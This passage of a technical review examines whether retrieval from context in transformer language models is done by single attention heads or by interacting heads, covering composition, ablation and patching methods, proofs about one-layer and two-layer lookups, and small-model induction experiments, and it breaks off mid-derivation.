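# Do single attention heads or interacting heads carry out retrieval in language models?

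## Attention heads, retrieval from context, and the two claims

Language models can find a fact in their prompt and repeat it or use it. For example, a user pastes in a long report and asks for the name of a contractor that appears once, on page 40. The model gives the name, although it never occurred in the training data. Researchers call this retrieval from context, as distinct from recall of facts stored in the model's weights during training. Most current language models are transformers, in which only the attention heads move information between positions in the text, so explaining retrieval requires explaining what the heads do. Researchers make two competing claims about this. One is that a small set of heads carries out retrieval, and that an experimenter can score and remove each head's contribution separately. The other is that retrieval depends on heads directing each other's attention,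 sharing the task or replacing a head that fails, and that measuring heads one at a time misses or misrepresents these interactions.

### The residual stream and one head's computation

A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

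Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the sum out. On entry to a given layer, the vector at position $i$ is exactly

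$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

The first two terms encode the token and its position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ in an earlier layer added at that position. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

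A head begins by multiplying the residual stream at each position by three matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. These vectors are short. In GPT-2 small the stream has 768 dimensions and each head works in 64. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to $i$. It divides the results by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the square root of the key's length, a scaling that Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain as protection against vanishing gradients in training. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at $i$. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the whole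 computation fits on one line:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The formula splits the head into two parts. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the split with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second reuses those patterns instead of computing new ones. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

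Elhage and colleagues also describe attention heads as "independent and additive", but the algebra shows independence only between heads in the same layer. The original description of the transformer stacked the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplied the stack by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head shows that the layer's output is the sum of the separate heads' outputs, so heads in the same layer cannot affect one another. A head in a later layer reads a stream that already contains what the earlier heads wrote, so it may depend on them.

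### A needle in a haystack

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, studied retrieval with a standard test called needle in a haystack. The experimenter hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text, the haystack, and asks a question that only the needle answers. Their haystacks ran from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, with the needle at ten different depths. They checked by hand that the model could not answer from its training. In their best-known example, the needle says that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to have a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the question asks what the best thing to do in San Francisco is.

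When the model has written "have a sandwich in" and has to produce "Dolores" (treated here as a single token), some head has to attend from the current position to "Dolores" in the needle, and its output-value matrix has to copy the information there so that the logit for "Dolores" goes up. Wu and colleagues call heads that do this often during the test "retrieval heads".

Finding the right position is harder for the head than copying from it. The head has to pick out one position among tens of thousands, and its attention score depends only on the two stream vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. At the start of the network, the vector at "Dolores" encodes only that token and its position, not San Francisco or sandwiches. If the vector contains information about either in later layers, an earlier component added it.

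Composition is the general term for one head's output changing what a later head does. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds, one for each of the vectors that the later head computes. Suppose head 1, in an early layer, attends to position $m$ and adds $W_{OV}^{1} x_m$ to the stream at some other position, from which head 2 later reads. Leaving out the attention weights, the possibilities are these:

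- Key composition changes what head 2 matches against. Head 1 might add something about the preceding words of the needle to the "Dolores" position. The attention score of head 2 then contains the term $x_i^\top W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1} x_m$.
- Query composition changes what head 2 searches for. Head 1 might bring "San Francisco" from the question to the current position, which adds the term $(W_{OV}^{1} x_m)^\top W_{QK}^{2} x_j$ to the score.
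- Value composition changes what head 2 copies. Head 1 might move "Dolores" to the full stop at the end of the needle, and head 2 might attend to the full stop and carry the name onward. The output of head 2 then contains $W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1} x_m$.

Value composition is the simplest of these. Two heads that move information in sequence have the same kind of effect as one head moving it, so Elhage and colleagues treat the pair as a single "virtual attention head" with its own attention pattern and output-value matrix. Key and query composition do not reduce in that way, because one head changes where another attends. Any given pair of heads may not compose at all. A head typically works in a space between a tenth and a hundredth of the width of the residual stream, so two heads can easily use parts of it that do not overlap. Experiments are needed to determine whether the heads that matter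 for retrieval compose.

### Removing heads, replacing activations, cutting paths

Most experiments in this field disable part of a model and measure how much worse it performs. Ablation means replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another randomly chosen prompt.

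The choice between zero and mean ablation matters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation preserves this average and removes only what varies across the reference prompts. In the needle example, averaging a head's output over prompts that name different parks would remove "Dolores" but keep the information that a park belongs there.

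*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the removal of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may lead the model to process the prompt as though it were a different one, or may contradict what the other components carry. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. For the median head or MLP on the same name-completion task, the loss under this constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resample ablation. They argue that the remainder is spoofing, because the optimal constant reveals no more about the prompt than the other replacements do. A large ablation effect is therefore weaker evidence that a head is important than it seems.

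Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on an original prompt and an altered one that differs in one respect, say a needle that names Dolores Park in one and Golden Gate Park in the other, then copies a chosen activation from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying from the altered prompt into the original, or noising, tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. Copying from the original into the altered prompt, or denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. A head that supplies the information that the answer is a park behaves the same on both, so patching will not reveal it.

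Removing or patching a whole head changes everything downstream of it at once. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only the signal that one component sends to another. The receiving head gets the sender's output from a different prompt, while the sender's other direct effects stay the same. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths from input to output. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) gives a compact example. The paper mean-ablates a group of first-layer heads, saves the resulting output of one second-layer head, and then runs the intact model with only that head's output replaced by the saved one. Any drop in performance comes from removing what the first-layer group contributes to that head.

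A coarser technique separates attention patterns from values. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) contrasts full ablation, which lets every later computation change, with pattern-preserving ablation, which zeroes a head but forces all later heads to keep their attention patterns from the intact run. Under the second procedure, a head that only directs another head's attention appears to have no effect, because the other head's attention pattern is held fixed. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about whether the same head in the same model matters if they used different ablations.

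### What each view predicts

On the independent-heads view, each head contributes to retrieval separately and the contributions add up, so single-head measurements explain the behaviour. If removing any one of ten heads lowers performance by half a unit, removing all ten should lower it by five. A head's effect should be the same whether or not the others are present, and ranking heads by their individual effects should identify the best set to remove. Cutting only the path from one head to another should change little, since each head's contribution reaches the output independently.

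The coordinated-heads view holds that relations between heads explain retrieval, and that measuring heads one at a time misses or distorts those relations. It predicts that the effects of removing heads individually will not add up to the effect of removing them together. A head could matter a great deal in the intact model but not at all once another head is removed, or the reverse. Some heads that score zero on their own should be essential in combination. Where one head depends on another's output, cutting the path between them should damage retrieval even though both heads still work.

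Few researchers hold either view without qualification. Wu and colleagues, whose work is the usual reference for the single-head view, describe fewer than 5% of a model's heads as "largely responsible" for retrieval from long contexts, but they also say that these heads compensate for one another. Elhage and colleagues call heads independent and additive, but report that induction heads, which predict that a sequence seen earlier will repeat, rely entirely on a head in the previous layer to determine where to attend. Wang and colleagues describe 26 heads in seven classes with distinct roles, including backup heads that take over only when the experimenter disables the usual ones. Kadem and Zheng review the debate over whether attention explains a model's decisions and find the same tension between specialised and redundant heads. They note that a common test of explanations assumes that removing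 one component has the same effect whether or not another is present, which they judge to be frequently false in neural networks.

Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "coordination" can refer to very different relations between heads. In a serial dependency, one head depends on another's output, so removing either breaks the same function. In a redundancy, either of two heads can do the job, so removing only one has little effect. Heads can also work in parallel, each contributing separately to the right answer. A parallel arrangement may involve dozens of heads and still be fully consistent with the independent-heads view, since their effects are additive. A finding that retrieval involves many heads is therefore no evidence of coordination in the sense at issue here.

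When Wu and colleagues disabled only some of the retrieval heads, the model recovered part of the needle, for instance the sandwich but not the park. They interpret this as the heads compensating for one another, but the model would give the same incomplete answer if each head carried a separate piece of the needle and the heads exchanged nothing.

### Three models with the same joint result

An invented example shows what a measurement needs in order to separate these relations. The measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Here the right answer is "Dolores" and the wrong one is "Golden", the first word of Golden Gate Bridge, which the model tested by Wu and colleagues recommended after they disabled its retrieval heads. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 6, and removing heads A and B together reduces it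 to 0. Three different models could produce these values.

In the first, A and B both attend to "Dolores" and each adds 3 to the difference. In the second, A marks the position of "Dolores" as part of the sentence about San Francisco, and B uses the mark to attend there and copy the word. Without A, B attends somewhere else, and without B, nothing copies the word. In the third, A copies the word and contributes all 6. B is in a later layer and writes only if the stream does not yet contain the answer, in which case it adds the full 6.

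The interaction between two heads is the loss from removing both minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone:

$$I(A,B) = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

| Relation between A and B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Serial | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 − 12 = −6 |
| Mutual backups | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 − 0 = +6 |

Removing both heads has the same effect in every row, so a collapse in retrieval after joint removal shows that the pair matters but not how the two heads relate. Single removals can also mislead. In the serial model, the two single losses add up to 12, twice the total that could be lost, and in the backup model, both heads look dispensable. Distinguishing the three models requires comparing the joint removal with the single ones.

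In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) interpret the interaction between two heads as the change in one head's effect when the other is removed. Removing B lowers the effect of A from 6 to 0 in the serial model, raises it from 0 to 6 when the heads back each other up, and leaves it at 3 in the additive model. They also show that for larger sets of heads, the joint loss contains a further term for every subset of two or more, so testing pairs may not be enough. For example, if any one of three heads could do the job alone, removing one or two of them would cause no loss.

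The choice of metric also affects whether heads appear to interact. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector shifts the logit difference by an amount that depends little on its starting value. The change in probability depends much more on the starting value. If "Dolores" and "Golden" are the only candidates, a logit difference of 6 gives "Dolores" a probability of 99.8%, a difference of 3 gives 95.3%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. In the additive model, removing either head alone would then lower the probability by about 4.5 percentage points and removing both would lower it by about 50, an interaction of roughly +41 points, so two independent heads would look like backups for each other. Accuracy is misleading in the same direction, since the model still answers correctly after either head is removed.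 Needle-in-a-haystack tests usually score the answer as right or wrong, or by its overlap with the needle, so this problem may affect much of the evidence.

Averaging can hide an interaction as easily as a bad unit can create one. Suppose that A and B depend on each other serially on half of the prompts and back each other up on the other half. The average losses are 3, 3 and 6, which match the additive row of the table. An average interaction near zero therefore supports the independent-heads view only if the interaction is also near zero on each prompt.

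A negative interaction also doesn't prove that one head feeds the other. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an AND circuit, in which a third component, C, responds only when it receives input from both A and B. Removing A, B or both would each cause the full drop of 6, although neither head uses the other's output. To distinguish this circuit from a serial dependency, an experimenter has to patch the path from A to B and see whether the answer changes.

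## Theory: what one head can look up and what needs two

For simple models, researchers can prove which lookups a single head can do and which depend on an earlier head's output. Most of these proofs cover one-layer attention models, where no head can use another head's output. When a small two-layer model can do a lookup that a single layer of similar size cannot, the advantage comes from passing information between heads.

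### One layer of attention

In a one-layer model without MLPs, the heads read vectors that encode only a token and its place in the text. Elhage and colleagues expand such a model into a sum of separate paths from input to output. One path runs straight from the current token to the logits, and can only learn which token usually follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other path goes through one head. At position $i$ the head adds

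$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, M_{c,\,t_j}$$

to the logit of each candidate next token $c$. Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $M$ is a fixed table of how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. The head can therefore learn three-token patterns, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For example, "keep" earlier in the text and "in" as the current token make "mind" more likely.

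In these patterns, the attention weight links "keep" to "in", and the table links "keep" to "mind", but nothing links all three. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in trained one-layer models. The skip-trigram description is also a simplification, because the softmax makes the weight on "keep" depend on every other token the head can attend to.

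A single layer can still copy. In one trained model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the logits of the tokens they attended to, judging by the eigenvalues of their tables. But these heads attend to tokens that are plausible continuations based on the training data. Such a head might repeat "Park" after "Dolores" if the two often occurred together in training. It can't use the fact that one unfamiliar word immediately followed another in the prompt.

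### Two heads in sequence

Suppose the prompt is "The city hired Kestrel Paving. Kestrel", the next word should be "Paving", and the model has never seen the two words together. Treat each word and the full stop as one token. Two heads can do this lookup if the first one marks every position with the token that came before it:

| Position | Token | Mark from the first head | Match with "Kestrel"? |
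|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | (first token) | no |
| 2 | city | after "The" | no |
| 3 | hired | after "city" | no |
| 4 | Kestrel | after "hired" | no |
| 5 | Paving | after "Kestrel" | yes |
| 6 | . | after "Paving" | no |
| 7 | Kestrel | after "." | no |

The first head, in layer 1, is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous token and adds that token's identity to the residual stream vector, in a different part from the position's own token. The vector at position 5 now encodes both "Paving" and "after Kestrel".

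The second head, in layer 2, is the induction head. At position 7 it forms a query from "Kestrel" and compares it with keys computed from the marks, which is an example of key composition. Only position 5 matches, so the head attends there. Its output-value matrix copies the token itself, which raises the logit of "Paving".

Without the first head, the vector at position 5 encodes only "Paving" and its position, with no mark of the "Kestrel" before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this vector has nothing in common with the second "Kestrel". An induction head that finds no match attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing. A head that matched tokens directly would find the earlier "Kestrel" at position 4 and copy "Kestrel" instead of "Paving".

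Without the second head, the marks are still in place, but nothing moves "Paving" to position 7. The previous-token head can't do it, because at position 7 it attends to the full stop. If either head is missing, the whole prediction is therefore lost, as in the serial row of the earlier table.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head in each of two layers is enough for this lookup, without MLPs. The first head needs only the tokens' relative positions, while the second needs only to compare their content. Because the comparison doesn't rely on which words usually go together, the mechanism should also work on meaningless text. Elhage and colleagues tested this with random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

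Models can use another arrangement if the stream contains position embeddings. A first head at position 7 can attend to the earlier "Kestrel" and copy its position, 4. A second head then adds one and attends to position 5. This is query composition, and it still takes two heads in sequence.

Retrieval from a long document usually requires matching a phrase, since a single word such as "in" may occur thousands of times. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can match on any fixed number of preceding tokens. Earlier constructions used three layers.

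### How large a single layer would have to be

The induction heads task asks for this lookup at every position: output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can do it only if

$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

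where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension, $p$ the number of bits of precision and $n$ the length of the input. The product has to grow at least in proportion to the length. This holds even with an alphabet of three symbols. It also holds whatever the model computes from the vector at each position after attention, so an MLP on top doesn't help.

The proof uses the transformer as a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of $k$ bits. Bob has a number $i^*$ and must name the bit at that place in Alice's string. Only Alice may send a message, and she doesn't know Bob's number. She has to send at least $k$ bits, because otherwise two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would give the same answer for both even at a place where their bits differ.

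Alice and Bob now build an input for the transformer. Before each of Alice's bits, Bob puts a "?" if it is the bit he wants and a 0 if it isn't, and a final "?" ends the sequence. If Alice has 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the input is

$$0\;1\;\;0\;0\;\;?\;1\;\;0\;1\;\;?$$

The token that followed the previous "?" is 1, so a transformer that solves the induction heads task gives Bob his answer. At the last position, each head's output has the form

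$$\frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

where $A$ and $Z_A$ are sums over Alice's positions, and $B$ and $Z_B$ are sums over Bob's positions and the final "?". In a single layer, the key and value at a position depend only on the token there and its place. Alice can therefore compute her two sums without knowing anything about Bob's tokens. For each head she sends $A/Z_A$, which is $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of $Z_A$, each rounded to roughly $p$ bits. Bob adds his own sums and finishes the computation. The whole message takes about $hmp$ bits, and since it must contain at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, the bound follows.

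The argument fails with a second layer because Alice can no longer compute her sums alone. A previous-token head in layer 1 writes Bob's symbol into the position of Alice's bit, so the keys that layer 2 reads at Alice's positions depend on Bob's number. The two-layer solution needs only constant $h$ and $m$, and precision that grows with the logarithm of $n$. Doubling the prompt length doubles the minimum size of a one-layer model, but adds only a constant number of bits of precision to the two-layer model.

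The implications for actual models are less clear. For one layer of GPT-2 small at 16 bits, counting only the dimensions in which each head works, the product is 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288, while the model accepts at most 1,024 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out induction by a single layer of that size. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that one layer cannot compose two functions under a similar condition, that the functions' domain is larger than the number of parameters in the layer.

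### More heads in the same layer

A task can also need two heads when neither reads from the other. In endpoint selection, the input is a bit, two words and a fixed query token, and the model must output the first word if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The query is always the same, so a head's scores for the two words can't change with the bit. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) recounts a proof that one head followed by a linear classifier can't do this task, but two small heads can.

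In an invented example, two heads, A and B, contribute to the first word's logit minus the second's. When the bit is 0, A adds 0.9 and B subtracts 0.5, so the total is +0.4 and the model picks the first word. When the bit is 1, it draws most of A's attention away from the words, so A adds only 0.1 while B still subtracts 0.5. The total is then −0.4, and the model picks the second word. Without A, the model always picks the second word, and without B, it always picks the first.

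The interaction is still exactly zero, so a task that provably needs two heads can fit the independent-heads view.

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, extended this to an exact count. If the word to retrieve depends on whether $k$ bits contain an even or odd number of ones, a single attention layer without an MLP needs exactly $k+1$ heads. Extra width or precision can't make up for a missing head. In the proof, each head's output is a fraction, and every term in its numerator and denominator depends on one token. Putting $k$ fractions over a common denominator gives products of $k$ terms, so each product depends on at most $k$ bits. But the correct word depends on $k+1$ bits at once: the $k$ selectors and one for the order of the words. As a result, each product sums to zero over all inputs when inputs with one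 answer are given a plus sign and inputs with the other a minus sign. This couldn't happen if a model with $k$ heads were always right.

### Lookups of several hops

Some questions require one lookup to find out what to look up next. A report might name the director of Kestrel Paving on one page and give the director's home town on another. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study an abstract version called the $k$-hop induction heads task. Their example is the string

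$$b\,a\,e\,b\,c\,a\,b\,e\,b\,d\,e\,a$$

The last token is $a$. The previous $a$, at position 6, comes just before the $b$ at position 7, so the one-hop answer is $b$. The model then repeats the step from position 7. The previous $b$, at position 4, comes just before $c$, so the two-hop answer is $c$.

Sanford and colleagues prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, with one head per layer and constant width, where one might expect to need about $k$ layers. Fewer layers are enough because each layer works on all positions at once. After two layers, every position can hold a pointer to its own one-hop answer. A head in layer 3 follows that pointer and copies the pointer stored there, which gives a two-hop pointer. Layer 4 does the same with two-hop pointers, which gives four-hop pointers. Each added layer doubles the number of hops, and each head depends on all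 the heads below it.

Small trained models followed the same pattern. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five handled up to 8 and six handled up to 16, and the attention patterns closely matched the intermediate pointers. However, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports trained language models that did their lookups one hop at a time. Interventions on the first intermediate entity had the most effect in the first layer, and interventions on the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3. Models can therefore learn the doubling method, but they may well learn the one-hop-at-a-time method instead, which needs a number of layers proportional to the number of hops.

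The lower bounds on depth are weaker than the constructions. Sanford and colleagues show that the number of layers must grow with $\log k$ when the heads are small, but their proof assumes a conjecture about how many rounds of communication a network of computers needs to tell one long cycle from two shorter ones. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves, without such an assumption, that a decoder-only model with $L$ layers can't compose a sequence of $L$ functions if heads times dimension times precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem would apply to a model with the product of 12,288 from above only if $n$ exceeded about $10^{1047}$.

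Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a single layer with $k$ heads can't do $k+1$ hops at any width or precision, so a single layer with one head can't do two hops. For ordinary one-hop induction, their result requires only one head, so the bound on size remains the relevant one.

A shallow model can also pass information forward by generating intermediate results as tokens before it answers. Sanford and colleagues show that, for a one-layer model, the number of these tokens must grow in proportion to the number of hops unless the layer is very large.

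### When one head is enough

Other mechanisms can do the previous-token head's job. In *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add to attention a short convolution that mixes each position's vector with those of its neighbours before the head computes keys, queries or values. If the convolution delays the keys by one position, the key at "Paving" encodes "Kestrel". They prove that one head in one layer can then solve associative recall, in which the last token has occurred once before and the model must output the token that followed it the first time.

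In their experiments, a one-layer model of this kind kept perfect accuracy on sequences longer than those in training, and none of the two-layer alternatives did. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) compared one-layer models on a version of the task with many queries. The attention model levelled off before fully solving it, while Mamba and Hyena, which have built-in convolutions, solved it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* applied the same idea, under the name "smeared keys", to small language models.

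The lower bound for one layer thus reflects the need to move information between neighbouring positions. In a standard transformer, only attention heads can do that, so the mark has to come from an earlier head.

Other lookups need no mark, because the key and the value are already at the same position. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives a construction for inputs where position $i$ holds a pair $(a_i, b_i)$ and the model must return the $b_i$ paired with a given $a$. If exactly one pair matches, one head with precision of order $\log n$ can put all its attention on that position and copy the value.

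Ordinary text contains a few cases like this. Tokenisers often have a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but split the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". That token contains both the part to match and the part to copy.

In a deep model, earlier components may already have put "Kestrel" and "Paving" into one vector, which lets a later head find and copy the name in a single step. That head counts as retrieving the name alone if the analysis starts from the vectors it reads, but not if the analysis starts from the original tokens.

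### Induction in trained models

A trained model may use more heads for induction than the two that a proof shows are enough. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model composed with just one earlier head. After fixing a bug in their code, they found that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic arrangement does carry over to larger models, where Wang recovered the known induction circuits from the weights alone by finding the strongest connections between heads.

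Large models also match on more than a token's identity. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines an induction head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 as the model processes a poem in which "gleam" rhymes with an earlier "dream". At the end of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream" and copies it, which predicts that this line ends too. The query encodes an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key encodes a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The copying works as it does in the simple case, but a previous-token head that moved only the word "dream" would not supply this key. Some component also has to work out how the word sounds, and an MLP could do that before or after a head moves the information to the line break. If several heads move this information, removing any one of them might leave the rhyme intact.

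## Small models trained to test how heads depend on each other

Researchers can train small models to study how many heads a model uses for induction after training and whether those heads depend on each other, which proofs can't show. They can save a model hundreds of times during training, change its architecture, or fix one part of its computation while the rest continues to train.

### The sudden appearance of induction heads

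For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 language models through training. The smallest had between one and six layers. To see how much a model gained from its prompt, they measured how much lower its loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats during a short period early in training, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

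Induction heads formed in the same period. The researchers detected them by repeating a sequence of 25 random tokens and measuring how much each head attended to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. One-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little from the longer context.

We would expect this timing if induction depends on two heads. But Olsson and colleagues point out a confound, which is that the models may have learned at this point to pass information between layers in general, and other mechanisms that need several heads may have formed alongside induction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* finds that the timing also depends on context length. In a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of that length.

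A change to the architecture gives stronger evidence. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j^{\text{smeared}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. A weight near 0 delays the keys by one position, like the convolution described earlier. One-layer models with smeared keys improved suddenly, which ordinary one-layer models don't, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual. So in trained language models too, something other than an earlier head can supply the preceding token.

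Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time, and found that induction heads account for almost all of the gain from context in small models without MLPs. Their main results use pattern-preserving ablation, which hides any effect a head has on where later heads attend. In these models, it also guarantees that removing two heads in the same layer changes the logits by the sum of their separate effects, apart from a final rescaling. The experiment therefore identifies the heads that write the answer, but can't test how those heads find it.

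In a comment published with the same paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how closely the attention of individual heads matches the theory. Scherlis replaced one head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's reduction in loss this recovered. For a previous-token head, perfect attention to the preceding token recovered 99%, so the head did almost exactly what the theory describes. For an induction head, a simple rule for matching one token recovered about 65% and matching two tokens added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

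### Eight heads for one lookup

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained an even smaller model, with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Training took about seven minutes on a laptop. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The model had to give that character's label. The researchers assigned labels at random in every sequence, so the model could only find the answer in the prompt.

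For much of training, accuracy stayed at about 50%, because the model had learned only to choose between the two labels in its input. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99%. By the end, all eight heads in layer 2 attended more to the right label than to the wrong one. Head 3 did this first and most strongly.

When Singh and colleagues removed Head 3 from layer 2, accuracy fell to about 98%. Removing any other single head from the layer had almost no effect, so by this test every head looks nearly dispensable. They then kept only one head in the layer at a time. Head 3 alone also reached about 98%, and Head 2 alone reached 75%.

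They describe the heads as additive because the loss fell at each step when they switched heads on one at a time from strongest to weakest, with or without Head 3. But the accuracies don't fit the additive row of the earlier table. Removing Head 3 lowers accuracy by about 2 points, and so does removing the other seven heads together. Removing all eight would leave the model unable to tell which label belongs to which character, so accuracy would have to fall by about 50 points. Measured by accuracy, Head 3 and the other seven look like backups for each other.

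Both descriptions can be correct. As in the Dolores example, independent contributions look redundant in accuracy measurements whenever each one alone is enough to rank the right answer first.

The model didn't need all eight heads to learn the task either. Singh and colleagues trained it again from the same starting weights with only one layer-2 head active, once for each head. Every version reached near-perfect accuracy, but later than the full model.

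The evidence on whether the weaker heads specialise is mixed. If they had formed to correct Head 3's mistakes, they should have done unusually well on the 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences that Head 3 got wrong when acting alone. They mostly did worse than usual, which suggests that those sequences are simply hard. But Head 3 was less reliable at copying two of the five labels, and two heads that formed later copied those labels almost perfectly once the researchers corrected their attention.

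### Which earlier heads the induction heads use

Three of the eight heads in layer 1 attended to the preceding token. To find out what layer 1 supplies, Singh and colleagues removed groups of its heads while holding fixed either the attention patterns or the values in layer 2.

| Layer-1 heads removed | Accuracy with layer-2 attention fixed | Accuracy with layer-2 values fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
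| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads matter only because they direct attention in layer 2, so pattern-preserving ablation alone would have missed them. The other five heads hardly affect where layer 2 attends, but they change what it copies. The trained model therefore contains value composition, which the standard two-head construction for induction doesn't include or need.

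Singh and colleagues then kept only one head in each layer and tried every pair. With the layer-2 values held fixed, six pairs exceeded the 50% accuracy expected from choosing at random between the two labels. The best pair reached 90%. Head 3 in layer 2 could work with any of the three previous-token heads, and one of those three could work with three different induction heads.

The induction heads in layer 2 depend on the previous-token heads in layer 1 as a group, but usually not on any particular one. Cutting a single path between two heads could therefore have little effect, even though the model relies on layer 1 to direct attention in layer 2.

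### Fixing part of the computation during training

Singh and colleagues also investigated why induction appears suddenly. They used a method they call clamping, which holds some of the model's activations at ideal values throughout training. The rest of the model then learns as though the part of the problem those activations handle were already solved.

A simple product shows the idea. Suppose a model must learn three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product should be 1, and its loss is

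$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = -(1-abc)\,bc$$

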